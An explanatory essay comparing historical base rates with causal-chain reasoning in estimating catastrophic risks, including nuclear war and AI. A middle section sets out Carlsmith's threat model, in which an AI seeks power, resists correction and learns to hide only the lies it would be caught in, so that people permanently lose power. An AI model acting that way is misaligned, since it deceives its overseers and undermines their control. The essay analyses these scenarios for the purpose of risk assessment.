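# Historical base rates and causal mechanisms in disagreements about the risk of catastrophe

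## Two ways to estimate the chance of something that has never happened

Forecasters can give probabilities more than a hundredfold apart for the same possible catastrophe. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 22 people in April and May 2023 how likely artificial intelligence was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. By the end of the study, the median answer was 0.12% among the eleven sceptics and 20% among the eleven people who were worried about AI.

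The organisers picked the two groups because they disagreed, so nobody should read the gap as the spread of expert opinion in general. It is still a very large gap to find between well-informed people who had spent two months on each other's arguments. And nobody can settle it by looking up the answer, because no existential catastrophe has ever happened. (A catastrophe, without the adjective, is a lesser event: one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.)

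People disagree about the risk of catastrophe partly because they estimate it in different ways. One way is to ask how often similar events have occurred. Another is to work out, step by step, what would have to happen for this particular event to occur. Psychologists call the first the outside view and the second the inside view, terms that go back to a textbook project in Israel.

### The curriculum committee

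In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman put together a team to write a curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he recalls that after about a year of Friday meetings the team had an outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons, and thought it was getting on well. He asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers clustered around two years, and none exceeded two and a half.

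Then he asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert in curriculum development, how long other groups building a curriculum from scratch had needed from the same point. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished. Of those that had, he could not think of one that took less than seven years or more than ten. He rated this team slightly below average, though a few minutes earlier his own estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The team carried on and finished eight years later. By then the ministry had lost interest, and no school ever used the book.

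Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, drew the general lesson that people tend to treat the problem in front of them as unique and so neglect the statistics of the past. The team had taken an *inside view*, estimating the outcome from the causes and steps that would produce it in this case, such as the number of chapters left and the speed of writing so far. A forecaster who takes an *outside view* sets those details aside and estimates an event's chance from how often similar events have occurred. The *reference class* is the set of past cases that the forecaster counts as similar enough, here Fox's other teams. The *base rate* is the frequency of the event within that class, here 40% for failure.

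Fox knew both the plan and the record of the other teams, but oddly, he used only the plan until somebody asked him about the others.

In Kahneman's version of the outside view, a forecaster starts from the base rate and then adjusts it for the details of the case. Asked to guess the height of a woman in New York, one should start with the average for women in the city, and then go higher on learning that her son plays centre for his high school basketball team. Kahneman concedes that the near-perfect match between Fox's numbers and the eventual eight years was a fluke. He claims only that a properly chosen reference class will show roughly where the answer lies, and may show that the inside view is far from it.

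The record of other people's projects is a better guide than a close look at one's own, mostly because a plan contains only what the planner thought of. Divorces, illnesses and quarrels with the bureaucracy delayed the curriculum, and no sensible person would have put any one of them in the schedule. But many such mishaps are possible, and if twenty unrelated ones each have a 5% chance of happening, at least one will happen about 64% of the time. The other teams had mishaps too, so their completion times already included the resulting delays, without anyone having to list the causes.

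Planners have since turned this into a procedure. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) describes it for large building projects that run late and over budget. The forecaster gathers comparable past projects, works out how their costs or completion times were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. The American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005 as a supplement to traditional forecasts, not a replacement.

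### When the count of past events is zero

Each part of that procedure requires a good number of past cases with different outcomes. Suppose Fox had remembered ten earlier teams, none of which had failed. Dividing zero failures by ten teams gives a failure rate of zero, which nobody should believe, because it would make failure impossible. The clean record fits many different failure rates almost equally well. All ten teams would succeed about 60% of the time if the true failure rate were 5%, and about 99% of the time if it were 0.1%. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other, is only about 1.7, even though one failure rate is fifty times the other.

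The count alone is not enough to choose between them, so the choice also depends on the *prior*, the probability that a person held before taking the evidence into account. The prior hardly matters for a late textbook, because the record clearly shows that 40% of the teams failed. It matters a lot when the record is empty.

The adjustment step gets harder too. Fox could say that Kahneman's team was slightly worse than average because he knew what average looked like. If an event has never occurred, no one can compare the cases that led to it with the cases that did not, so a forecaster who thinks the risk is higher than usual has no record for estimating how much higher. Forecasters can also choose to count different things, such as years, new technologies, or species that met a cleverer rival, and the choice can change the answer a great deal.

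The past cases may also be too different from the new one to be grouped with it. In *The Outside View's Domain*, Yudkowsky accepts that base rates work for predicting how long it takes to write a textbook or finish Christmas shopping, because a similar process, with similar unforeseen delays, produces the outcome each time. He doubts that they carry over between processes with very different internal causes. As a warning, he cites an ancient Greek argument that infers the pattern of life and death from that of waking and sleeping. On this view, a long record of technologies that did not kill everyone is good evidence about the next technology only to the extent that it works like the earlier ones.

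That is a fair objection, but it doesn't restore much confidence in the inside view. The planners mistakenly trusted a detailed story that left things out, and a story about the end of the world can leave things out just as easily. Having no past cases weakens the usual correction for overconfident stories without making the stories less overconfident. If anything, the problem is worse for predictions of catastrophe, because textbook writers eventually discover that they were wrong.

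### What counts as an outside view

People now trust the outside view well beyond the cases where it earned its reputation. In *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, Kokotajlo (2019) reviewed the results of a large forecasting tournament in which some amateurs were unusually accurate, and was enthusiastic about their methods, which included starting from the outside view. By 2021 Kokotajlo had concluded that the term "outside view" was doing more harm than good.

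He complained that people now used it for extending a trend line, averaging several methods, deferring to experts or the market, adjusting intuitively for a suspected bias, or giving less credence to an idea because it sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses he saw involved a reference class. He listed one well-known model of AI timelines as an example of both what people called the outside view and what they called the inside view. He thought any of these methods might be sound, but the studies that support reference classes don't support the others, and the shared name makes this easy to miss. He wanted people to drop both terms and describe the method they were using.

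Some readers thought this went too far. In their experience people usually make clear which kind of outside view they mean, and it would be enough to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". They may be right about ordinary conversation. In arguments about catastrophe, though, the confusion matters more, because "the outside view says it's very unlikely" can mean that someone has counted cases, or that someone finds the whole idea a bit silly. (*Inside/Outside View*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, also notes that the meaning has expanded.)

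The term is best kept to its narrow sense, an estimate based on how often similar events have happened. Trend lines and expert surveys are different methods. Yudkowsky adds a useful rule of thumb, which is that a forecaster is drawing an analogy if the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another. The analogy may still be good, but the success of reference classes in predicting delays in finishing textbooks is not evidence that it is.

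### Who uses which method

People who rely on base rates are often *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts in scored tournaments. Those who rely on mechanisms are more often *domain experts*, specialists in the risk in question. From June to October 2022, both groups estimated such risks and tried to persuade each other in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

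The 2023 study was a follow-up, and its two camps roughly fit the pattern. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, while the worried group were domain experts. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group gave such arguments more weight, and several of its members thought base rates were a poor guide to a technology that might change everything. But two of the sceptics were domain experts, and several people in the worried group had strong public records on short-run forecasts.

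Both sides also use both methods. The sceptics often argued that a long series of things would all have to go wrong before humanity died out, and that multiplying the probabilities gives a small number. This is an inside view, because it sets out a causal pathway and estimates the steps. The worried group pointed out that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent species, such as the large mammals of most continents. This is an appeal to the historical record, or an analogy by Yudkowsky's test. One worried participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out once humans appeared.

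The argument about long chains also works in either direction. A sceptic lists the steps to extinction and finds it unlikely that all of them will occur. One of the worried participants listed the things that had to go right for humanity to survive, and found it just as unlikely that all of them would. Multiplying the probabilities can't establish which outcome is the default and which one depends on many things happening.

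Most forecasters would agree that one should combine methods. The essay *Model Combination and Adjustment* recommends building several models of both kinds and weighing them against each other, much as statisticians do. This is sensible advice, but people who follow it can still disagree about the weights. One person might let a causal argument shift the base rate by a factor of two, and another by a factor of two hundred.

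### Three senses of "irreducible"

"Irreducible" can mean at least three things when it describes a disagreement that has outlasted months of discussion, and they require different responses.

A disagreement may be irreducible *in practice* because the people involved will not change their minds. Pride, loyalty to a group or dislike of the other side's style of reasoning might stop them, in which case different people or better rules for the discussion might help. But the fact that people didn't change their minds is weak evidence that they were unwilling to. The participants in 2023 mostly exchanged arguments and, as Rosenberg and colleagues point out, got very little new evidence about what AI would do, so they had little reason to change their minds.

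The disagreement may be impossible to reduce *in time*, because no evidence that could move the two sides will arrive before the decisions have to be made. The same study looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would narrow the gap, and one of the best would be expected to close only about 5% of it. That figure probably understates how much the gap could narrow over a few eventful years, because it covers a single question and the participants did not say how they would react to several surprises at once.

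People with low estimates may be slow to raise them, and so look stubborn, even when they are open-minded. Part of the reason is arithmetic. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 0.1% therefore cannot expect more than a 1 in 10 chance of ever rising to 1%, because a 1 in 10 chance of 1% already contributes the full 0.1% to that average.

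Finally, a disagreement may be irreducible in principle, if ideal reasoners with the same evidence could still differ. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a philosophical paper on group decisions, summarises a famous result against this. Robert Aumann showed that rational agents who begin with identical priors, and who have common knowledge of each other's rationality and current estimates, must end up with the same estimate. But the paper also notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in real disputes. This doubt is especially relevant to events with no record. Both camps in the 2023 study accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humanity would go on living safely beside something smarter than itself.

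Suppose the two median forecasters were ideal reasoners with priors of 0.12% and 20%, or odds of about 1 to 832 and 1 to 4. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, so if they agree on every likelihood ratio, their odds will always differ by a factor of about 208. Evidence that favours catastrophe by a factor of ten would raise the sceptic's estimate to about 1.2% and the worried forecaster's to about 71%. The gap in percentage points would widen even though neither had made a mistake. Equally strong evidence against catastrophe would instead lower their estimates to about 0.012% and 2.4%. With enough strong evidence, both would end up close to 0 or close to 100%, and the difference in priors would stop mattering, but for a catastrophe that evidence may come too late to be useful.

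## The case for starting from the historical record

A forecaster can take a new technology seriously and still expect the world to absorb it slowly. Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, for example, that the sceptics in the 2023 study gave a median forecast of a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains of cognitive work. Yet their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group. If the sceptics are right about the pace, people will have centuries to notice and respond to problems.

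People who start from the record also distrust stories about how a catastrophe would happen. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2023), Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argues that stories are good for explaining a risk but bad for estimating it, because most are far too specific to be probable. A nuclear war that starts with a false radar warning is less likely than a nuclear war from any cause, but it is easier to picture and so may feel more likely. Steinhardt also thinks that stories include too few causes. Even a medieval forecaster who understood plague well would probably have left climate out of a forecast of the Black Death. On the leading account, a changing climate in Asia drove rodents towards populated areas, and famine had weakened Europeans before the plague reached them.

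Sceptics also distrust long theoretical arguments, an attitude that a comment on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* calls epistemological conservatism. Readers of the summary by Rosenberg and colleagues argued about whether this distrust is fair. One suggested that the worried group has to rely on arguments with many steps because, unlike the sceptics, it is predicting a break with precedent. Another agreed but said that this doesn't help the worried group, because long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong no matter why people make them. On this view, a long argument that fails to persuade forecasters with good track records is probably wrong too.

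Some people who hold this position care mostly about policy. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* points out that actuarial tables help people hedge against risks because they use base rates, and questions whether governments should divert money to dangers that nobody can quantify accurately. Even Carl Sagan, who warned about nuclear winter for years, wrote that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than claims with lower stakes.

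### Turning an empty record into a number

None of this determines how low an estimate should be. To estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, a forecaster needs a rule that gives a probability above zero, and statisticians have several. The oldest is the *rule of succession*, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century while working on the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow.

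Suppose that an event has the same unknown chance, p, of happening each year, and that the years are independent. The chance of n years in a row without an event is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Laplace assumed that, before seeing any evidence, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally probable. Multiplying this flat prior by (1 − p)ⁿ, and rescaling so that the total probability is one, gives a curve that peaks at p = 0 and falls more steeply as n grows. The average value of p under this curve, 1/(n + 2), is the chance of an event next year. If s events have occurred in n years, the chance is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is the frequency of events after adding two imaginary years to the record, one with an event and one without.

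The *Jeffreys prior*, named after the British statistician Harold Jeffreys, puts more weight on values of p close to 0 or 1 than a flat prior does. Its density is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). Its appeal is that applying the same method to the odds, or to some other rescaling of p, gives the same answer. Using this prior amounts to adding half an event and half a quiet year to the record, so the estimate is (s + ½)/(n + 1). For a record with no events, this is 1/(2n + 2), or about half of Laplace's figure.

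The *rule of three* needs no prior, but it gives an upper bound on p instead of an estimate. The bound is the value of p above which n quiet years in a row would be surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5%, the bound satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound, which does not mean that p has a 95% chance of being lower, because that claim would need a prior.

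### Eighty-one years without nuclear use

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Given 81 years without nuclear use, Laplace's rule gives a 1/83 chance of use next year, or about 1.2%. The Jeffreys prior gives 1/164, or about 0.6%. The rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper confidence bound of 3/81, or about 3.7% a year.

Over longer periods the numbers get much larger. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of m more quiet years after n of them is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For the 74 years to 2100 this is 82/156, or about 53%, which leaves a 47% chance of at least one use. With the Jeffreys prior the chance of staying quiet is roughly the square root of the same fraction, and the chance of at least one use is about 28%. (Repeating Laplace's 1.2% for 74 years would give 59%. The correct figure is lower because the 1.2% is an average over many possible rates, and each further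 quiet year makes the lower ones more probable.)

These estimates are not reassuring. Eighty-one years without nuclear use is a small sample, and it is compatible with quite a high annual risk. Starting the count just after the last use also lowers the estimate. If the count includes 1945, nuclear weapons were used in one year out of 82, and Laplace's rule gives a probability of 2/84, or about 2.4%, for next year.

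A defender of lower estimates can fairly reply that Laplace's prior set the risk too high. It implies a 50% chance of nuclear use in the first year, and only a 1 in 82 chance that the world would get through 81 years without any. Few people who believe in deterrence would say they thought that in 1945. If a forecaster had instead started at 0.1% a year, with as much confidence as if they had seen one use in a thousand years, their estimate after 81 years without use would be 1/1,081, or about 0.09%. The 81 years would hardly have changed the estimate, so the forecaster would have to defend its low starting point with something other than the record since 1945.

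A nuclear weapon could also be used without causing a catastrophe. The two bombs of 1945 killed far less than a tenth of humanity, and a future use might stop at one bomb. To turn a 47% chance of use into a chance of catastrophe, a forecaster has to multiply it by the share of nuclear uses that would escalate that far. There is no useful record of that share, so a forecaster who starts with a simple count also has to think about how wars escalate.

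### Counting failed predictions

Another way to estimate a base rate for a catastrophe that has never happened is to count predictions instead of years. People have forecast the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. The followers of the American preacher William Miller expected the Second Coming on 22 October 1844. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. By Steinhardt's count, the last major famine had ended in 1961. Someone who hears a new prediction of catastrophe can reasonably ask why it should be right when the earlier ones were wrong.

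However, it is easy to become too certain because past predictions failed, and the rules above show how much certainty those failures support. Suppose a historian collected 100 serious, independent predictions of human extinction, all of which had failed. Laplace's rule would give the next one a chance of about 1%, and the rule of three would allow up to 3%. To get down to 0.12%, the sceptics' median for AI in the 2023 study, Laplace's rule would need about 830 failures. The historian might find that many by including every preacher who named a date for the end of the world. But a preacher's reading of scripture and a physicist's calculation are not obviously the same kind of evidence, and a list of only the careful predictions would be much shorter.

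A long run of false prophecies is a reason to give the next prophecy little weight and return to the base rate, but not to estimate a risk below it. If a smoke alarm goes off every morning, its owner learns to ignore it, but the house is no less likely to burn down. Some predicted catastrophes also didn't happen because people acted on the warnings, as governments did when they restricted the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Simply counting failed predictions would class those warnings as mistakes.

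So the argument from failed predictions works best against someone whose only evidence is that intelligent people are alarmed, and it is much weaker when someone makes a specific claim about a hazard and anyone can check it.

### Two hundred thousand years of survival

Estimating very low probabilities requires a longer record, and the longest available is the survival of our species. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used it to put an upper bound on the risk of extinction from all natural causes together, including causes nobody has identified. This is an advantage over listing individual hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes, because a list can miss some.

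Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use a method close to the rule of three. If extinction has a constant annual rate μ, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. The chance of surviving that long is about 10% if the annual rate is 1 in 87,000, and about one in a million if it is 1 in 14,000. They therefore conclude that the true annual risk is probably below the first rate and almost certainly below the second. Over 74 years, these limits come to about 0.09% and 0.5%.

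The same rules that gave such worrying answers for nuclear weapons give tiny ones here, simply because n is so much larger:

| Record with no events | Laplace, next year | Laplace, next 74 years | Jeffreys, next 74 years | Rule of three, yearly ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 years without nuclear use in war | 1.2% | 47% | 28% | 3.7% |
| 200,000 years without human extinction | 0.0005% | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.0015% |

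Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tried counting from two million years ago, when the genus *Homo* appeared, which lowers the likely limit to 1 in 870,000 a year. This is more questionable, because several species of *Homo* died out during that time, and the period counts as free of extinction only because at least one survived.

The shorter record has good independent support, however. The highest of the estimates they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for a single species. Other human-like species typically lasted between 600,000 and a million years. Asteroids at least five kilometres across arrive about once every six million years. Eruptions of a thousand cubic kilometres or more may come as often as every 17,000 years, which would be more frequent than the limit allows if each one threatened extinction, but the largest eruption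 of the past two million years happened only 74,000 years ago and humans came through it. (They also checked whether survivorship bias could make the record misleading, and judged a large effect implausible.)

The bound excludes new technologies because it assumes that people today face the same hazards as their ancestors, or smaller ones. Humans have lived with nuclear weapons for about 0.04% of those 200,000 years, and the rest of the record would look the same whether the weapons were harmless or certain to kill everyone within a century of their invention. The relevant record for anything new starts when it first appears, which leaves forecasters with only a few decades of data.

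Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that man-made risks are probably larger than natural ones. They illustrate this with John F. Kennedy's remark that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in 1962 would have been more than four times their most cautious upper limit on natural risk. This shows how easily a modern risk could exceed the natural one, but not that it does, because the one in a thousand is a supposition and Kennedy's odds were one man's impression.

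The historical record is still useful for hazards that modern life has changed but did not create. Someone might claim that a natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing extinction. To be consistent with the record, they would have to believe that modern conditions such as air travel have multiplied the danger by at least 14, or by at least 870 on the strictest limit. They may have good reasons to believe this, but the record shows how large an increase they need to justify.

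### Counting the catastrophes that did happen

Humans have never gone extinct, but they have suffered lesser disasters, and counting those avoids the problem of estimating a rate from zero events. Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and divided each death toll by the world's population at the time. He found 17 events that each killed at least 1% of humanity in less than a decade. Eight were famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven have occurred since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year.

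For events that killed at least 10% of the world's population, Steinhardt gives a rate of 0.2% a year, which implies about a 5% chance in 25 years and about 14% by 2100. These events are close to the usual definition of a catastrophe, though they could last up to ten years instead of five. Here too, a forecaster who starts from history does not necessarily end up with a small number.

That 0.2% is more an extrapolation than a count. The full list in Steinhardt's working draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, contains only two events above 10%, both before 1500: the Plague of Justinian in the 540s and the Black Death in the 1340s. Steinhardt noticed that, above 1%, an event ten times as deadly is about ten times as rare, and he got the figure by applying this pattern to the rate since 1500. Two events in about two thousand years would give 0.1%, and Laplace's rule, applied to the empty record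 since 1500, gives 0.19%. The agreement is reassuring for a threshold of 10%, because events that deadly have happened.

Extrapolating to extinction is much riskier. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* describes earlier work that fitted 111 types of statistical distribution to war deaths between 1816 and 2014 and found extremely low yearly chances of a war that kills everyone. It then repeats the analysis with conflicts from 1400 to 2000. This is probably the clearest case of a wider reference class producing a very low estimate. But no war on Steinhardt's list killed as much as 5% of humanity, so the estimate depends on how the fitted curve behaves far beyond the last data point. Most of those wars also took place before anyone had a weapon that could destroy a city. Estimates can vary widely even for well-studied natural hazards. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used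 to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) quotes a researcher who compared two estimates for extreme solar storms and could place the probability only "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

Steinhardt's record has weaknesses, which he mostly acknowledges. Many old death tolls are guesswork, and historians have probably missed some early disasters. The rate of catastrophes may also have changed. Using a looser threshold of 0.1% of humanity, he counts nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century, and one of each in the second. Better food production may have made famines permanently rarer, but he is less confident that the peace among great powers will last.

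He also argues that the record helps to identify what is actually new, in reply to the objection that technology has made the present too different from the past for base rates to mean anything. People have invented a great many technologies, and by his definition none has caused a catastrophe, so being a new technology cannot raise the estimate far above the base rate. A new thing would be more worrying if it resembled the causes of the catastrophes on the list, which were mostly large natural events, organisms that copied themselves and that their victims had not adapted to, and organised groups seeking land or power.

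This is a good reply, but it slightly understates the role of technology. A technology can matter a great deal without directly causing deaths. Smallpox, which killed about six million people in Mexico in 1519 and 1520, arrived there on European ships.

Three present-day threats meet this test. Engineered pathogens copy themselves, and human bodies have not adapted to them. Nuclear weapons make the worst wars worse. AI can copy itself and may be able to coordinate in much larger groups than people can. Steinhardt expects AI to add about 10 percentage points to the 5% chance of a catastrophe in the next 25 years. Only the 5% comes from the historical record. The other 10 points depend on how he thinks AI works and which of its properties he thinks are dangerous, so someone could accept every entry on his list and consistently add one point or thirty instead.

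## The case for starting from causal pathways

People who start from causal pathways think that forecasters have to estimate the risk from any really new danger by working out how it could do harm, as Steinhardt did to reach his extra 10 points for AI. A new cause has no record of its own, so a forecaster who relies only on the record has to assume that the new cause works like the old ones, which is also a claim about causes.

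*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart soon after its launch in January 1986. The night before, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at the company that made the booster rockets had argued for a delay. They feared that the rubber seals in the boosters would stiffen in the cold and let hot gas through. All 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned safely, so Laplace's rule would have given the next one a 1 in 26 chance of disaster, whatever the weather. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on, but they knew what the seals had to do and why cold rubber might fail to do it, which was reason enough for alarm even though NASA had never lost a shuttle. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that the probabilities people need to manage risks are often imprecise and contested, and have to come from experts' qualitative judgments.

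Waiting for a better record also means accepting more losses. NASA would have had to lose several shuttles to estimate a failure rate from losses alone, and an existential catastrophe can happen only once, so waiting could never produce a record of several cases.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explains why AI might be a danger of this kind. He argues that an agent with plans will usually find power useful, whatever its goals are. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but a capable agent with the wrong goals would actively try to spread and would have a reason to resist correction.

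Carlsmith expects some smaller failures to come first, but doubts that they will provide enough of a record. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. A long run of good behaviour would then look the same whether the developers had fixed the problem or the system had learned what gets caught. In November 2025, when leaving Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that researchers will have to make very fast progress in a field where they can't learn by trial and error from the failures that matter most.

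### Building an estimate from parts

A hospital that has never had a blackout can still estimate the chance of one. Its engineers would draw a *fault tree*, which starts from the failure and works backwards to its possible causes. The hospital loses power only if both the mains and the backup fail. The backup fails if the generator doesn't start or its fuel is bad. Suppose the mains fail in 10% of years, the generator fails to start 2% of the time and the fuel is bad 1% of the time.

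When any one of several causes is enough, the engineers multiply the chances that each does *not* happen and subtract the result from one. The backup therefore fails 1 − (0.98 × 0.99), or about 3%, of the time. When every cause has to happen, they multiply the chances that each does happen, so the risk of a blackout is 10% × 3%, or about 0.3% a year.

That last step is only right if the 3% already takes the mains failure into account. Suppose one mains failure in ten comes from a flood that also drowns the generator in the basement. Floods alone then cause a blackout in 1% of years, and the total is about 1.3%, more than four times the first answer. The engineers should have asked how often the backup fails *when the mains are down*, which is a conditional probability. For a chain of three events the rule is:

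P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Beard and colleagues describe chains like this as a way to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event, by treating it as the result of several events that do have precedents. Analysts have used both trees and chains for nuclear war. The hospital's engineers can look up how often generators fail, but people who forecast the effects of AI mostly have no such figures and must use their judgment at each step. Writing out the steps still helps, because two people who disagree about the overall estimate can look for the step where they disagree.

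### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand with reasonable accuracy what they could do by gaining power over people. His argument has six premises about what will happen with such systems by 2070, and he gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true.

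Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters for the same six figures. They worked alone at first, then questioned each other on a shared platform, and gave their last answers in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Product so far | Superforecasters, 2023 | Product so far |
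|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Versions that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
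| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith gives the third premise 40%. He thinks developers who train AI by rewarding good results don't directly control or understand the goals it ends up with, but that penalising visible power-seeking may work quite well and that they have decades to improve. At the fifth step, he stresses that a trillion dollars is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the end of human control. He thinks things would look dire by then, but that people might still recover.

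Carlsmith acknowledges that the 5% is a rough estimate. When he used low and high figures for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. In his post of November 2025, he gave a "double-digit" probability, without a deadline, that the technology would destroy humanity's entire future, and said that working through the most promising safety plan he knew of had made him more pessimistic.

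The superforecasters' combined probability for the first three of the six premises was 42%, twice Carlsmith's. They were less worried than he was about what would happen once people had built dangerous systems. Their estimate was lower than his by a factor of eight on the fifth premise, and by a factor of about two and a half on each of the fourth and sixth. Carlsmith regards the sixth as largely a question of ethics, on which he sees less reason to defer to forecasters. Even if the superforecasters had accepted his 95% for that premise, their overall probability would have been only 0.5%, a tenth of his.

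How soon powerful AI arrives therefore matters little to this disagreement, which is mostly about whether people would contain a serious failure. AI has improved so much since 2021 that 65% for the first premise now looks low, but raising it to 100% would increase Carlsmith's total to only about 8% and the superforecasters' to only about 0.3%. The other figures might change too, since an early arrival leaves less time to make such systems safe.

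Carlsmith lowered his estimate only slightly in response. The written reviews hadn't persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on such distant questions, and he already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. But he accepted that he had to lower it a little, because higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident.

### Detailed stories and long chains

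Steinhardt's complaint that stories are too specific has a well-known basis in psychology, the *conjunction fallacy*. Two events together can never be more probable than either alone, but people often judge that they are. In the early 1980s Amos Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, presumably because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

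Multiplying the probabilities in a chain partly corrects this, since each added condition can only lower the total. Premises can also be broad enough to cover many stories. Carlsmith's fifth premise would be true whether AI systems gained power by hacking, making money or building weapons, and whether there were one such system or thousands. He still has a doubt that multiplication can't remove. The whole picture feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He also admits that most of the people he discusses it with were already concerned.

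Yudkowsky thinks that breaking an event into stages and multiplying their probabilities can make the event seem too unlikely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each stage, and so a 2% chance of passing all six. When Yudkowsky wrote about this, Trump had passed four of them. Two more at 50% each would have left him with a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

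Yudkowsky calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy* and attributes it to three errors. Forecasters underestimate how much they would have learned by the time the early stages had happened. They treat a stage as necessary when the event could happen without it. They also avoid probabilities close to 0 or 100%, so any event looks improbable if it is split into enough stages.

The first error can be very large when the stages share a cause. Suppose there is an even chance that governments and companies handle AI badly, and that each of four stages towards catastrophe has a 90% chance if they do and a 10% chance if they don't. Each stage on its own has a 50% chance, and multiplying the four together gives about 6%. But each stage that happens is evidence of bad handling, which makes the next more likely. If the earlier stages have happened, the second has an 82% chance, the third 89% and the fourth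 90%, so the correct total is about 33%.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, made this complaint about the six premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He pointed out that an argument that pulls people towards 50% at every step will lead them to 12.5% after three steps and about 1.5% after six. Carlsmith had tried to guard against this with a three-premise version, whose premises he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. This also comes to about 5%, but it isn't an independent check, because Carlsmith deliberately made the two versions consistent. Soares gave the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which comes to 77%.

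Carlsmith replied that some arguments do depend on many things happening. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, it is right to multiply the probabilities. Where the steps share a cause, he would make that cause a separate premise, such as whether Trump is a very effective campaigner.

Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* defends the method more generally. Yudkowsky had criticised Kaufman's estimate of the chance that future doctors could revive someone frozen after death. Kaufman answered that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and that he knew of only one plausible route to revival. Companies also use such chains to predict how many people will complete every step to becoming a customer, and in his experience they do much better than a single guess. He thought two supposed failures were too few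 to condemn the approach.

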